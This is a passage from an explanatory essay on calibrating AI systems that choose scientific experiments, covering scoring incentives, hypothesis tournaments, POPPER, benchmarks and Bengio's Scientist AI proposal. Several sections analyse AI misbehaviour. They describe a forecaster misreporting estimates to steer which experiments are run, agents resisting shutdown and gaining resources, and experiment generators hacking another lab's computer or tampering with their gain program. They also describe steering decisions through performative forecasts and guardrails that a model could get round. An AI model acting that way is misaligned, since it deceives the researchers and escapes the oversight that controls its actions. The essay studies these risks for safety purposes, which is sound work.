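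Even these guarantees do not remove the optimiser's curse, because they apply to one design drawn at random from the generator. If the laboratory draws 300 designs and runs the one with the highest lower bound, it selects for bounds that happen to be too high, and Choi warns that his guarantee does not hold after selection. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their intervals to compare several values of λ and pick one with an acceptable balance of high predictions and narrow intervals, which creates a similar problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a generator by its intervals makes the choice depend on the same data as the intervals, so the guarantee no longer holds.

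An alternative starts from a generator that the laboratory already trusts, with a record of how often its designs broke some rule, for example by specifying a protein that cells can't make. A new, more ambitious generator is allowed to propose a design more often than the trusted one did, up to a limit. If no design becomes more than three times as likely, for example, a 2% failure rate can rise to at most 6%. The method uses the trusted generator's record to find a looser limit than this worst case would require, while still keeping the average failure rate below what the user will accept. Its guarantee accounts for choosing the limit this way. In tests on biological sequences, a moderate limit improved the search for designs because the system wasted fewer evaluations on impossible ones. The method controls the rate of one defined failure but doesn't make the system's predictions about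 a design more accurate.

### The experiments nobody runs

All these methods assume that the system reports its actual estimates. A proper scoring rule encourages this when every forecast gets a score, but a laboratory can only score forecasts about the experiments it runs. If those forecasts also determine which experiments it runs, a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting its estimates to influence the choice.

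Suppose a laboratory has money to test one of two catalysts and asks a forecaster how likely each is to beat the best yield so far. The forecaster believes that catalyst A has a 50% chance and catalyst B has a 10% chance. The laboratory tests the catalyst with the higher forecast and scores that forecast by the Brier score. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25, because the laboratory tests A, whose result is hard to predict. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 5% chance, the laboratory tests B instead, and the expected penalty drops to 0.09.

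The laboratory now tests the catalyst that is five times less likely to succeed, yet the forecaster's record looks excellent because, over many such decisions, the forecasts of 10% come true 10% of the time. The false forecasts of 5% are missing from the record because nobody tests catalyst A.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied this situation and proved that no symmetric scoring rule has good incentives when the decision-maker takes the option with the highest stated chance of success. A symmetric rule, like the Brier score, gives a 10% forecast of success the same score when the option succeeds as it gives a 10% forecast of failure when the option fails. They also worked out which rules do have good incentives for a single forecaster. Under such a rule, the forecaster must gain when the laboratory picks the option most likely to succeed. For example, the laboratory could award 2q − q² points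 if the tested catalyst succeeds and −q² if it fails, where q is the forecast. A forecaster who believes the chance is p expects 2pq − q² points, which reaches its maximum of p² when q = p. The forecaster therefore expects 0.25 points from honest forecasts and 0.01 from steering the choice to B.

The laboratory would then test the right catalyst but learn nothing reliable about B, because the forecaster earns the same for any forecast about B below 50%. Othman and Sandholm prove that if several forecasters influence the choice by trading in a market, good incentives are impossible under this decision rule, because a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

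### Giving every design a chance

The problem goes away if the laboratory sometimes runs the lower-ranked design. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, show how to restore the incentives of a proper scoring rule, even with several forecasters. The laboratory gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen option by that chance.

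Suppose the laboratory tests the catalyst with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. It multiplies the Brier penalty by 1.11 if it tests the favourite and by 10 if it tests the other. The table shows the forecaster's expected penalty for the honest report and for the false one.

| Forecasts for A and B | Only the favourite tested | 90/10 choice, plain score | 90/10 choice, weighted score |
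|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 5% and 10% (false) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Choosing at random is not enough, because the false report still has the lower penalty under the plain score. Dividing each penalty by the probability of testing that catalyst corrects this. A catalyst with a 10% chance of being tested then contributes its penalty a tenth as often but ten times as heavily, so the two effects cancel. The expected total is the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, whichever catalyst the laboratory prefers. The forecaster can't change that total by steering the choice, and the honest report minimises the expected penalty for each forecast.

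The disadvantage is that individual scores vary much more. If the forecaster honestly gives B a 10% chance and B is tested and succeeds, the penalty is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This happens in only one decision out of 100, but the penalty is about 24 times the average. If the laboratory tested its second choice only 1% of the time, the penalty for the same event would be 81, and the event would happen once in 1,000 decisions. The score would still be fair on average, but telling a good forecaster from a bad one would take far more decisions.

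*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version for human forecasters, who trade securities and expect the same payoffs as under the scoring rule. The incentives also matter for a language model if developers train it on its score, even though it has no use for payoffs. If they train it only on the experiments it recommended, it could learn to discourage the laboratory from running uncertain ones, even if nobody intended that. A laboratory that compares systems by such scores would favour those that do this.

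Even if the system is honest, scoring only the chosen experiments leaves its underestimates uncorrected. The laboratory runs the designs that the system overrates and discovers the error, but nobody runs a good design that the system underrates, so that mistake can persist for years.

### Setting aside runs for scoring

If a laboratory only needs to know how far to trust predictions about the designs it runs, the results of the designs it chose earlier are enough. Suppose the last 30 recommended catalysts yielded, on average, six percentage points less than predicted. The laboratory can subtract six points from the next prediction without running extra experiments. It would have to estimate the correction again if the system started choosing from 100 designs rather than ten, or if the generator started proposing a new kind of catalyst.

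To find out whether the system is right about the designs it rejects, the laboratory has to run some of them. It could reserve a tenth of its runs for designs drawn at random from all the candidates. The system should make its forecasts before the draw, and the laboratory should record each design's chance of being drawn. A laboratory that runs 500 experiments a year would then have 50 random ones. If the system gave each of these a 70% chance of success, the observed success rate would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Fifty runs would therefore be enough to detect a true success rate of 50%, but not one of 65%.

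The number of good results lost by choosing some experiments at random depends on how much better the system's choices are than random ones. In GOLLuM's benchmarks, about 36% of the conditions it tested were among the best 5%, so replacing five of 50 runs with random ones would lose between one and two of the 18 good reactions. This estimate leaves out what the surrogate might learn from the random runs, which would sometimes be more than it learns from testing another variant of the leading condition.

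Uneven odds can reduce the number of successes lost to scoring. In the example of the two catalysts, testing the second choice 10% of the time lowers the chance of success per decision from 50% to 46%. If the forecasts had been 50% and 48%, the chance would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. A laboratory could therefore draw mostly from designs that the system ranks close to the top and give the rest a small chance. The scores would be noisier, however, because the rare runs of low-ranked designs would have very large weights.

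Random selection should exclude some designs. A laboratory can't run a dangerous experiment just to check whether the system was right to call it dangerous, so random runs can only test the forecasts for designs that have passed a safety review.

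## Rankings, surprise and error control as substitutes for calibration

Random runs can check a system's probabilities only if it outputs them, and several well-known AI research systems do not. Google's Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses against each other, AutoDiscovery looks for results that change a language model's assessment of a hypothesis, and POPPER limits how often it accepts a false hypothesis. A system can do well by any of these standards and still be badly calibrated.

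### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature*) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist states a research goal, and the system writes hypotheses, reviews them and compares them in pairs. For the top-ranked hypotheses, the language model simulates a scientific debate before choosing a winner based on novelty, correctness and testability. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200, which is updated after each win or loss using the Elo system used in chess.

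In the standard Elo system, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. *ART* (2025), which describes a tournament for language models' answers, uses K = 32 and gives the example of a 1,600-rated competitor meeting a 1,400-rated one. The favourite's expected score, E, is 0.76. Under the standard rule, it gains 7.7 points for a win and drops 24.3 for a loss, so the ratings stay the same on average if it wins 76% of the time.

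Elo ratings can therefore be well calibrated, but as forecasts of which hypothesis the judge will prefer. Suppose hypothesis A, that yeast needs gene X to make lysine, has a 90% chance of being true, and hypothesis B, that gene X helps yeast sense oxygen, has a 5% chance. A judge that favors novelty might prefer B three times out of four, and B's rating would settle about 191 points above A's. This gap would correctly predict how often the judge prefers B, even though B is far less likely to be true.

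Ratings also don't measure the quality of the whole pool. Each match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the average stays at 1,200 whether most hypotheses are true or all are false.

The size of the rating gap between two systems depends on who judges them. *AInstein* (2025) reports ratings for AI systems that propose solutions to research problems, based on two sets of human preferences. The same two systems are 180 points apart in one set and 26 in the other, which gives the higher-rated system an expected score of 74% in the first set and 54% in the second. Each system played only about 20 matches in the first set, so chance may explain part of the difference.

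### The evidence that ratings track quality

The best evidence for Co-Scientist's ratings comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues gave the system each question as a research goal, grouped its answers into 50-point rating ranges, and found that answers in higher-rated groups were correct more often on average. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. Because some questions are easier than others, they also plotted how often Gemini alone correctly answered the questions in each group.

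This is evidence of discrimination, and it also gives the observed frequency of correct answers at each rating, which a calibration table needs. But those frequencies come from exam questions with known answers, and there is no reason to expect the same rating to correspond to the same success rate for new hypotheses about leukaemia.

In a harder test, Gottweis and colleagues used 200 hypotheses from biology papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. They checked how often the system's review scores, which are separate from the Elo ratings, were higher for a correct idea than for a wrong one. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5. The standard reviews reached 0.521, and reviews that also drew on lessons from earlier debates reached 0.597, which is still weak.

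The paper also reports that ratings rose as the system spent more computing time on 203 research goals, which means the judge preferred the later hypotheses. The ratings alone don't show whether those hypotheses are better science or just better at winning debates, because the system feeds recurring criticisms from the debates back into its prompts.

Experts ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three other models on 11 goals, without knowing which model had written which. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ordering would give an average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34, so the difference is well within what chance would produce. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

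Oncologists chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked the system for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. Four successes out of eight is encouraging, but the experts' choices contributed to that result and nobody tested low-rated drugs for comparison. The experiments therefore do not show whether a higher rating meant a higher chance of success. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly warns against treating laboratory-testable proposals as a broader scientific discovery.

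### Searching for surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) starts with a dataset and no research question. A language model proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them on the data, and builds new hypotheses on the results. The search favours lines of inquiry that have surprised the model before, while still trying less explored ones.

To measure surprise, the program asks the model repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. With GPT-4o it collects 30 answers each time. If k of the n answers beforehand are "true", the model's initial belief is a Beta distribution,

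Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

which represents uncertainty about a probability. The program then adds the later answers to the same counts to get the updated belief. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Its average over possible results, calculated before the test, would be the expected information gain if the model's beliefs followed Bayes' rule.

The search counts a result as surprising only if the average belief reaches or crosses 50%. Because the program pools the answers from before and after the test, a small change in belief can count when a much larger one does not. If the model called a hypothesis true in 60% of its answers before the test and 30% after it, the pooled share is 45% and the result counts. If the share fell from 90% to 20%, the pooled share is 55% and the result does not count.

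Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields including biology and economics, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. The system counted a result as surprising if it changed the model's belief, and it found 5% to 29% more such results than other search strategies with the same budget. In a separate study, people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific and technical subjects assessed hypotheses from four datasets. They were surprised by about 67% of the results that changed the model's belief, but by only 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model directly called surprising.

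However, the number of surprising results depends on the model's errors. Suppose a model tests 100 statements about yeast that textbooks already settle, 80 of them true, and updates fully on every result. If the model is calibrated and gives each statement an 80% probability, the 20 false ones count as surprises. If it is badly calibrated and gives each a 20% probability, the 80 true ones do. The badly calibrated model is therefore credited with four times as many discoveries, although biologists already knew all of them. A model that already had the textbook answers would be credited with none.

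The human study only partly reduces this concern, because about a third of the model's surprises did not surprise the raters. Raters did not need a degree in the dataset's subject, so specialists might have found more of the results familiar. Agarwal and colleagues describe the model's surprise as only a proxy for novelty to humans and suggest adding information from the scientific literature.

Searching for surprise also selects for mistakes in the analysis. In a sample from one dataset, annotators judged that about 98% of the analyses followed the experimental plan. Suppose the other 2% give the wrong answer, and the model's initial opinion is right for 95% of 1,000 hypotheses. The sound analyses produce 49 surprises and the faulty ones produce 19, so 28% of the surprises are errors.

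### Limiting false positives

Even correct analyses produce some false findings by chance. If a researcher runs ten independent tests of a false hypothesis and accepts it when any test is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a mistake is about 40%. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, which is designed to keep this chance at a chosen level α however many tests it runs.

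POPPER starts from the null hypothesis, for instance that the gene ZAP70 does not regulate production of the immune protein interleukin-2. A language model proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, and a second one tests it and reports a p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value,

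e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the e-values together. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the original hypothesis validated. At α = 5%, the product has to reach 20.

An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most £1, so a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each new test will finish with at most £1 on average. The chance of finishing with £20 or more is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above £1. This holds whenever the gambler stops, provided the decision to stop depends only on results already seen.

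In the published ZAP70 example, the first test has a p-value of 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5 with κ = ½. The second has a p-value of 0.0088, which gives an e-value of 5.3. The third test produced no p-value, and the fourth produced 0.00047, which gives an e-value of 23. The published total of 30.78 matches the product of the e-values if the third test counts as 0.5, and it is enough to validate the hypothesis at the 5% level.

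The guarantee requires each test to be valid given the earlier data, so the system can't look at a dataset before deciding what to test in it. The null hypothesis must also imply the statement that each test is designed to refute, and a language model decides whether it does. The second ZAP70 test checked whether the gene's activity correlates across tissues with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Genes that are all active in immune cells could correlate this way even if ZAP70 regulated none of them. In that case, a small p-value would count against a null hypothesis that was true, and the 5% limit would no longer hold.

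Even when every condition holds, the guarantee does not give the probability that a validated hypothesis is true, because that also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. The table assumes that POPPER tests 1,000 hypotheses and validates 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | True ones validated | False ones validated | Validated ones that are true |
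|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

All three rows satisfy the same guarantee, but a system that reported 95% confidence in every validated hypothesis would be roughly calibrated in the last row and badly overconfident in the first. A total of 30.78 also does not mean that the odds in favour of the hypothesis have risen 31-fold, because that would require the p-values for true hypotheses to follow the distribution implied by the conversion formula, and POPPER does not need to assume this.

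Huang and colleagues report that POPPER controlled its error rate in tests across six fields. It also matched nine biostatisticians and computational biologists at validating hypotheses, in about a tenth of the time. This is good evidence that it can filter a long list of machine-written hypotheses. To estimate the probability that a validated hypothesis is true, a laboratory would also need to know how often hypotheses from the same source are true.

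Experts can check a sample of a system's statements to estimate its accuracy. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that coordinates many data analyses and literature searches over a long investigation, and reports accuracy separately for three types of statement: data analysis, literature review and interpretation. Experts marked each sampled statement as supported or refuted. If they were unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, so the measured accuracy may be somewhat higher than that of the original text.

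The accuracy of each type of statement can serve as a simple calibrated forecast. If nine in ten data analysis statements prove correct, a reader can give the next one a 90% probability. But every statement of that type gets the same probability, just as all ten yeast strains got a forecast of 0.3, so the reader can't use it to tell which one in ten is wrong.

### How well agents spend a fixed budget

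These systems mostly evaluate hypotheses, but a laboratory also needs to know whether a system picks good experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests this with six research campaigns based on published laboratory studies, in areas such as catalysts, magnetic alloys and enzymes. An agent requests batches of experiments over three or four rounds. In five campaigns it receives the measurements recorded in the original study, and in the sixth it receives values from a model built in that study.

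An agent has to pass two tests. The discovery test checks whether it has measured enough good designs, and some campaigns also require those designs to be varied. The learning test checks whether its final model can rank designs that it was never allowed to measure. This test scores only the order, so a model whose predictions were all ten times too high would score the same as one whose predictions were accurate.

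Ten combinations of agent and language model made 180 attempts and passed both tests in 51. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 67%. For comparison, Wen and Liu wrote a reference strategy for each of the six campaigns, using approaches that a scientist in the field would recognise, such as screening broadly and then concentrating on the most promising designs. All six strategies passed.

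The reference strategies had a perfect record because Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that these strategies would clear them by at least 10%. When Wen and Liu redrew the data or changed the order of the designs, the reference strategies passed 118 of 138 times, still a higher rate than the best agent achieved on the original versions. Most agents learned from their results or brought useful knowledge to the task. By the second round, even in unsuccessful attempts, agents were choosing good designs at least twice as often as random selection would.

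Attempts often succeeded at either ranking designs or choosing experiments, but not both. Of the 129 failed attempts, 29 failed only the discovery test and 34 failed only the learning test. In the enzyme campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked unseen designs better than every other model except GPT-6 Astra. It found 195 good designs, more than the 190 required, but many were near-duplicates from the same families, and it covered only 142 of the 175 families required. A ranking scores each design separately, so taking the top of the list can fill a batch with experiments that repeat each other.

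### When the order is enough, and when it is not

If a laboratory is certain to run one more experiment and only has to choose which one, a correct ranking is enough. BED-LLM, for example, needed only the order of its scores to play Twenty Questions. Ranking is also easier than calibration, because a system can order two designs correctly while overstating both their chances of success tenfold.

The system has to rank experiments by their worth, however, rather than hypotheses by their plausibility. Testing a hypothesis that already looks 95% likely has a low expected information gain, so a laboratory that always tested its most plausible hypothesis would often learn very little.

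A ranking of hypotheses is not enough to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a test costs £10,000 and a success is worth £50,000. The test is worth running only if its chance of success is above 20%, but the top-rated hypothesis in a tournament might have a 60% chance or a 2% chance. Wen and Liu's benchmark avoids this problem by fixing the number of experiments in advance, so it can't show whether an agent would know when to stop. POPPER does stop early if the evidence is strong enough, but its rule does not weigh the cost of another test against its possible benefit.

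Ratings alone also can't show how many experiments a laboratory should budget for. If each proposal independently has a 30% chance of success, the laboratory needs to test nine to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each has a 5% chance, it needs to test 59. The ratings could be identical in both cases. Ratings also can't guide how to divide money between two research goals, because each tournament's ratings are relative to its own pool. A proposal rated 1,500 in one tournament may be a worse investment than one rated 1,400 in the other.

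A laboratory also has to refuse some experiments. Ranking ten designs by risk identifies the safest, but all ten may be too dangerous to run. To decide whether to refuse a design, the laboratory has to compare its estimated probability of harm with the highest probability it will accept.

A laboratory could convert ratings into probabilities by recording how often proposals at each rating succeed, as in the GPQA test with exam answers. It would have to test some low-rated proposals as well as high-rated ones. It would also need a new record whenever the judge or the source of the hypotheses changed, because the same rating could then correspond to a different success rate.

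## The Scientist AI proposal and the risk of harmful experiments

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions only with probabilities, and explains how developers could extend it to propose experiments. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist and the scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that is trying to build the system.

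The proposal responds to a worry about AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help with almost any goal, so a very capable agent might do both against its users' wishes. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of available actions, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They want the Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, but to only state probabilities and have no preference about what happens.

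### From answering questions to proposing experiments

In the basic system, a world model generates causal theories that could explain the data. An inference machine, a neural network, then estimates the probability of an answer by combining their predictions. A theory gets more weight if it explains the data well and is short. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight.

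For experiments, the plan adds an experiment generator and a gain estimator. The generator is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that builds objects in steps and samples them with probabilities proportional to a reward. Training it is like adjusting the flow of water through branching pipes until the amount that reaches each finished object equals its reward.

Suppose the generator first chooses between a growth test and a measurement of gene activity, and then fills in the details. Two growth tests have rewards of 3 and 1, and the only activity measurement has a reward of 4. The generator samples designs in proportion to their rewards. Each branch has a total reward of 4, so it chooses a growth test half the time, and within that branch it picks the test with the reward of 3 three times out of four. The three designs therefore appear 37.5%, 12.5% and 50% of the time.

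In the plan, a design's reward rises with its expected information gain about the theories. Sampling designs according to reward, rather than always taking the top one, produces more varied batches. It also gives every design with a positive reward some chance of selection, which a laboratory needs if it wants to score forecasts about designs other than those with the highest rewards.

How steeply the reward rises with the EIG greatly affects which tests the generator proposes. Suppose it can write one clean gene X test with an EIG of 0.531 bits, and 1,000 noisy ones with an EIG of 0.029 bits each. If the reward equals the EIG, the generator will propose the clean test only 1.8% of the time, because there are so many noisy ones. If the reward is the fourth power of the EIG, it will propose the clean test 99% of the time.

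Calculating the EIG of every candidate would take too much computing, so the gain estimator, a second neural network, learns to predict it from the design alone. Its training examples are simulated. A program samples an experiment ξ from an exploratory version of the generator, then a relevant theory θ from the posterior, then a result y that the inference machine considers likely if θ is true. The number that the estimator learns to predict is

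log₂ [p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ)].

For the clean test, with each hypothesis at 50%, this is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits when the result fits the sampled theory and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits when the result is misleading. A network that minimises squared error learns the average, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which is the EIG. The inference machine supplies p(y | ξ) directly, so the program avoids the inner average that makes nested Monte Carlo estimation computationally intensive.

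People then run or simulate the sampled experiments and add the results to the data. The system updates the weight it gives each theory, and the cycle repeats.

### Does this avoid building an agent?

Bengio and colleagues claim that this process could produce useful experiments without an agent that pursues goals. The claim rests on four premises:

1. The system's probabilities are close to those that Bayes' rule would give.
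2. The gain estimator is accurate for the designs that the generator proposes.
3. Training never rewards either model for its real effects, so neither acquires goals about the world.
4. People run the experiments, and choosing a series of them does not amount to pursuing a goal.

The inference machine only approximates Bayes' rule. Bengio's earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, distinguishes three kinds of error: leaving out plausible theories, including implausible ones, and giving the right theories slightly wrong probabilities. Bengio considers omissions the most dangerous, because the network will hardly ever sample a theory to which it gives almost no probability. The experiment that would test such a theory then looks worthless, like the gene Y test.

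Bengio suggests sampling theories from a more exploratory model and making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. It would then miss only theories that humans also miss. This would improve on a short list of candidates, but new experiments are often most valuable where the literature has no good theory. More computation brings the network closer to the correct posterior for the available data, but it can't correct a posterior that is wrong because the data are misleading or too few.

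The gain estimator has to be accurate for the experiments the generator proposes, which is difficult because the generator searches for experiments with high estimates. For example, the pool of gene X tests might also contain one faulty design that would reveal nothing but has an estimated gain of 0.9 bits.

| Design | Number in pool | True EIG | Estimated EIG | Share of proposals (reward = estimate) | Share of proposals (reward = estimate⁴) |
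|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Noisy tests | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 95.3% | 0.1% |
| Faulty design | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0% | 89.1% |

The steeper reward had made the generator good at finding the clean test, but now it makes the generator propose the faulty design most of the time. This is the optimiser's curse, which sampling reduces here but does not remove. A partial remedy is to recalculate the EIG of each proposed design from many fresh simulations before anyone runs the experiment. That would expose errors in the estimator's output, but not errors in the inference machine's probabilities, such as an assumption that dirty flasks are clean.

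The question-answering part plausibly would have no goals, because it learns from a fixed set of data and nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects its training. The generator's reward, however, is a prediction of how much people will learn if they run the design. This reward doesn't favor any particular theory, but it does favor people finding out which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes in its environment to others, and by that definition the generator has at least a mild goal.

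In the plan's defence, the generator's reward comes from simulated results, so it cannot learn by trial and error that certain wording persuades technicians to run its designs. Bengio and colleagues also explain why learning from a simulated world need not turn the Scientist AI into an agent: it considers many theories at once, keeps no memory between questions, and answers questions of every kind rather than only looking for actions that achieve a goal. These points describe the question-answerer better than the generator, which only looks for actions that bring information.

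Running experiments in series raises a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question would be a way to turn it into an agent. The research cycle does much the same thing, with people in between. A generator that scores each experiment only by its own result does little planning, but it misses experiments that become useful later, like the dye test on ordinary yeast. Training it on the total information from a long series would correct this. However, it might then also learn to favour early experiments that justify buying more equipment or extending the project, because these make later experiments possible. The proposal was meant to prevent the system from gaining resources in order to reach a goal.

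Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that asking the system for action plans could bring back such intermediate goals even without a formal reward. People can still stop the series after any experiment. The plan also allows for narrow systems trained on a single field, since most research stays within one. A system trained only on yeast metabolism would know little about budgets or persuasion. The claim is therefore fairly convincing for single experiments and short series in a narrow field, but much less so for a general system that directs years of research.

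### Tampering with the source of information

A system that designs experiments might also gain information by illegitimate means, and Bengio and colleagues say developers must guard against this. Simply faking a reading would not be rewarded. If the design is to record growth whatever happens, both hypotheses about gene X predict the same record, so the expected information gain (EIG) is zero.

Other shortcuts would score well. Breaking into another laboratory's computer to read its unpublished results on gene X might settle the question and gain a full bit. A design can also remove uncertainty about the future by forcing the answer. Suppose the system is unsure whether a culture will be contaminated next month, and the proposed design is to contaminate it on purpose. A program that compares the uncertainty before and after this design would give it a full bit, but the correct EIG is zero,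 because the answer is already certain in a world where someone contaminates the culture. A design could also alter the program that calculates the gain.

Bengio and colleagues reply by excluding such hacking from the scope of the experiment and having the system make its predictions for a hypothetical world that does not contain its own computations. This removes the incentive to alter the program, because the program does not exist in that world. But the other laboratory's computer does exist there, so a separate rule has to forbid breaking into it. Someone must anticipate each shortcut of this kind or rely on reviewers to notice it. A reviewer would notice an instruction to break into a computer, but might miss a more subtle shortcut in a long procedure.

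### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

Even an honest forecast can change the event it is about, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a laboratory asks how likely a difficult experiment is to succeed. If the forecast is below 50%, the laboratory gives the job to a trainee, who has a 20% chance of success. Otherwise it assigns its best technician, who has an 80% chance. A system that always forecasts 20% would be perfectly calibrated, and so would one that always forecasts 80%, so a system with a hidden preference could steer the laboratory by choosing between the two forecasts.

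Sometimes no forecast is right. Suppose the laboratory adds an antibiotic whenever the forecast chance of contamination is at least 50%, and the antibiotic reduces the true chance from 70% to 10%. A forecast of 70% is then too high because the laboratory adds the antibiotic, while a forecast of 10% is too low because it doesn't.

One solution in the 2025 plan is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system would then estimate a 70% chance of contamination, which is the figure the laboratory needs when deciding whether to use the antibiotic. But the laboratory would use the antibiotic because of the forecast, and only 10% of the cultures would become contaminated. The system's record would make it look badly calibrated even though its answers were correct.

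Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead have the system consider each number q that it could release. They look for a value that remains correct after its release, which means that

q = Q(event | someone releases the forecast q),

where Q is the system's estimated probability. In the example of the trainee and the technician, both 20% and 80% satisfy this equation. Separate, auditable code would choose between them by a stated criterion, such as the lower predicted harm. If no value satisfies the equation, the code can release the one that comes closest. For contamination this is just under 50%, which is about 20 percentage points too low. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest another criterion, which is to choose the forecast that commits least about the future. All these rules make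 the choice visible, but someone still has to decide which outcome the laboratory should prefer.

### Why information gain ignores harm

The formula for EIG has no term for harm, so an experiment on ordinary yeast and one on a dangerous virus can have the same EIG. Sometimes a more informative experiment is also more dangerous. For example, the most direct way to find out whether a modified virus spreads between people is to expose people to it.

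Bengio and colleagues therefore want another copy of the Scientist AI to act as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a proposed experiment causes harm, and block the experiment if that probability exceeded a threshold. Because safety rules are often ambiguous, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the experiment violates at least one of several plausible readings of a rule. People have to set the threshold, and it should depend on what is at stake.

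Suppose the company that valued the clean gene X test at £40,000 runs its tests beside a production plant, and contaminating the plant would cost £100 million. The test is worth running only if the chance of contamination is below 40,000/100,000,000, or 1 in 2,500. One theory about the strain without gene X is that it is as harmless as other yeast, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the plant. The other is that it releases a toxin, which raises the chance to 20%. The toxin theory has a probability of 0.5% under the correct posterior, but only 0.02% under the system's approximation.

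| | Correct posterior | System's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the toxin theory | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Chance of contaminating the plant | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected cost of contamination | £101,000 | £5,000 |
| Decision at a threshold of 1 in 2,500 | Block | Approve |

An error of less than half a percentage point reversed the decision. If the toxin doesn't affect growth, both versions make the same predictions about the flasks and give the test the same EIG. The error would also barely show in the system's record, because underestimating the chance of harm by this much worsens the expected Brier score by only about one part in a million. A system can therefore be well calibrated by any ordinary measure and still approve an experiment that it should block.

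The more cautious rule in Bengio's essay rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. If "plausible" means a probability of at least 0.01%, the toxin theory counts even at the 0.02% that the mistaken approximation gives it, and the guardrail blocks the test. But with a cut-off this low, some plausible theory may predict harm from almost every experiment worth doing. Bengio's formula for the rule multiplies the theory's probability by the chance of harm under it. With the approximation, this gives 0.02% × 20%, or 1 in 25,000, which is below the threshold, so the formula approves the test that the verbal rule would block.

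No version of the rule can account for a theory that is missing altogether. Bengio points out that the system would use the same posterior to choose actions and to check them, so a theory missing from one step would be missing from the other. The generator therefore couldn't deliberately exploit a danger that only the missing theory predicts. It could still propose a dangerous experiment by accident, and if it proposes thousands of designs, those that pass will tend to be ones whose risk the guardrail has underestimated.

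Risks that are acceptable one at a time also add up. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments, each with an independent 1 in 2,500 chance of contaminating the plant, the chance of at least one contamination is 33%. Bengio and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the system's outputs, but leave the details to future work.

The guardrail in that paper compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. On this scale, an increase from one in a billion to one in a million is about as large as an increase from one in a thousand to one in two. A single limit on the difference could therefore block trivial risks or allow serious ones. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by replacing very small probabilities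 with a fixed minimum before calculating log-odds. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the first increase would count as zero. The comparison also depends on withholding being the safe choice, which it may not be if the proposed experiment is a trial of an urgently needed vaccine.

### What LawZero has proved

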